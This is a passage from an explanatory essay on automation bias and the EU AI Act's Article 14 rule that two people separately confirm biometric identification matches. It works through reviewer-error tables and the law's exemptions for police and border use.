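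The experiments suggest that making operators aware of automation bias helps only modestly. The closest test was the lesson about errors, which made students less likely to obey false instructions but did not change their omission errors and had no effect on airline crews. The power to override an alarm helps only operators who already doubt it, so it would not help one who has mistaken a bag of crisps for a gun.

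The rules do not yet apply to most of the systems discussed here. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, now gives the date as 2 December 2027. For AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates, citing technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. It also softened a separate training duty, so that organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

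Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out wanted people by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But Article 14 allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Police are among the main users of cameras that identify people this way, so the rule could protect few of the people who pass them. It also would not cover software that labels behaviour without identifying anyone, such as the program at Kottbusser Tor. And it doesn't apply to police in London or schools in Maryland, which are outside the EU.

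### Whether two people can check an alarm

The students in pairs did no better than students alone, but the experiment did not test what the European rule requires. The pilot and co-pilot shared one screen, could talk to each other and were both responsible for watching it. The co-pilot also had sums to do. Nobody asked either of them to examine an instruction separately and confirm it before the pilot pressed a button.

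Shared responsibility can make each person work less, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 study in which people who watched a screen for brief flashes in groups made more than twice as many errors as people who watched alone. When two people review a match, each may relax in the same way, the first because somebody else will check it and the second because a colleague has already approved it.

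The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on the rule for combining the two reviewers' answers and on whether they review independently. Suppose each reviewer accepts 90% of correct face matches and 30% of false ones.

| Procedure | Correct matches accepted | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% |
| Two independent reviewers, either can approve | 99% | 51% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must approve | 81% | 9% |
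| Two reviewers, the second copies the first | 90% | 30% |

The London operators who always intervened when they disagreed were following the procedure in the second row. Article 14 requires the one in the third row, which would prevent most of the wrongful stops that a single reviewer lets through but would also miss about twice as many wanted people. If the second reviewer just copies the first, the second review adds only a record that two people confirmed the match.

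The word "separately" in Article 14 could mean that the two people must check separately from the machine or separately from each other. Only the second reading would produce the result in the third row of the table. To keep the two checks separate, a police force could show the match to each reviewer on a different screen and have both record an answer before they discuss it. It could also hide the similarity score and the alleged offence, which influenced some operators in the British trials. The reviewers would also need enough time.

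Even then, the two would not be fully independent, because a stranger who closely resembles the suspect could fool both of them. An identity check would settle the question better than a third or fourth reviewer. But the European rule requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, and stopping a man in the street to ask for his papers already counts as acting on it.
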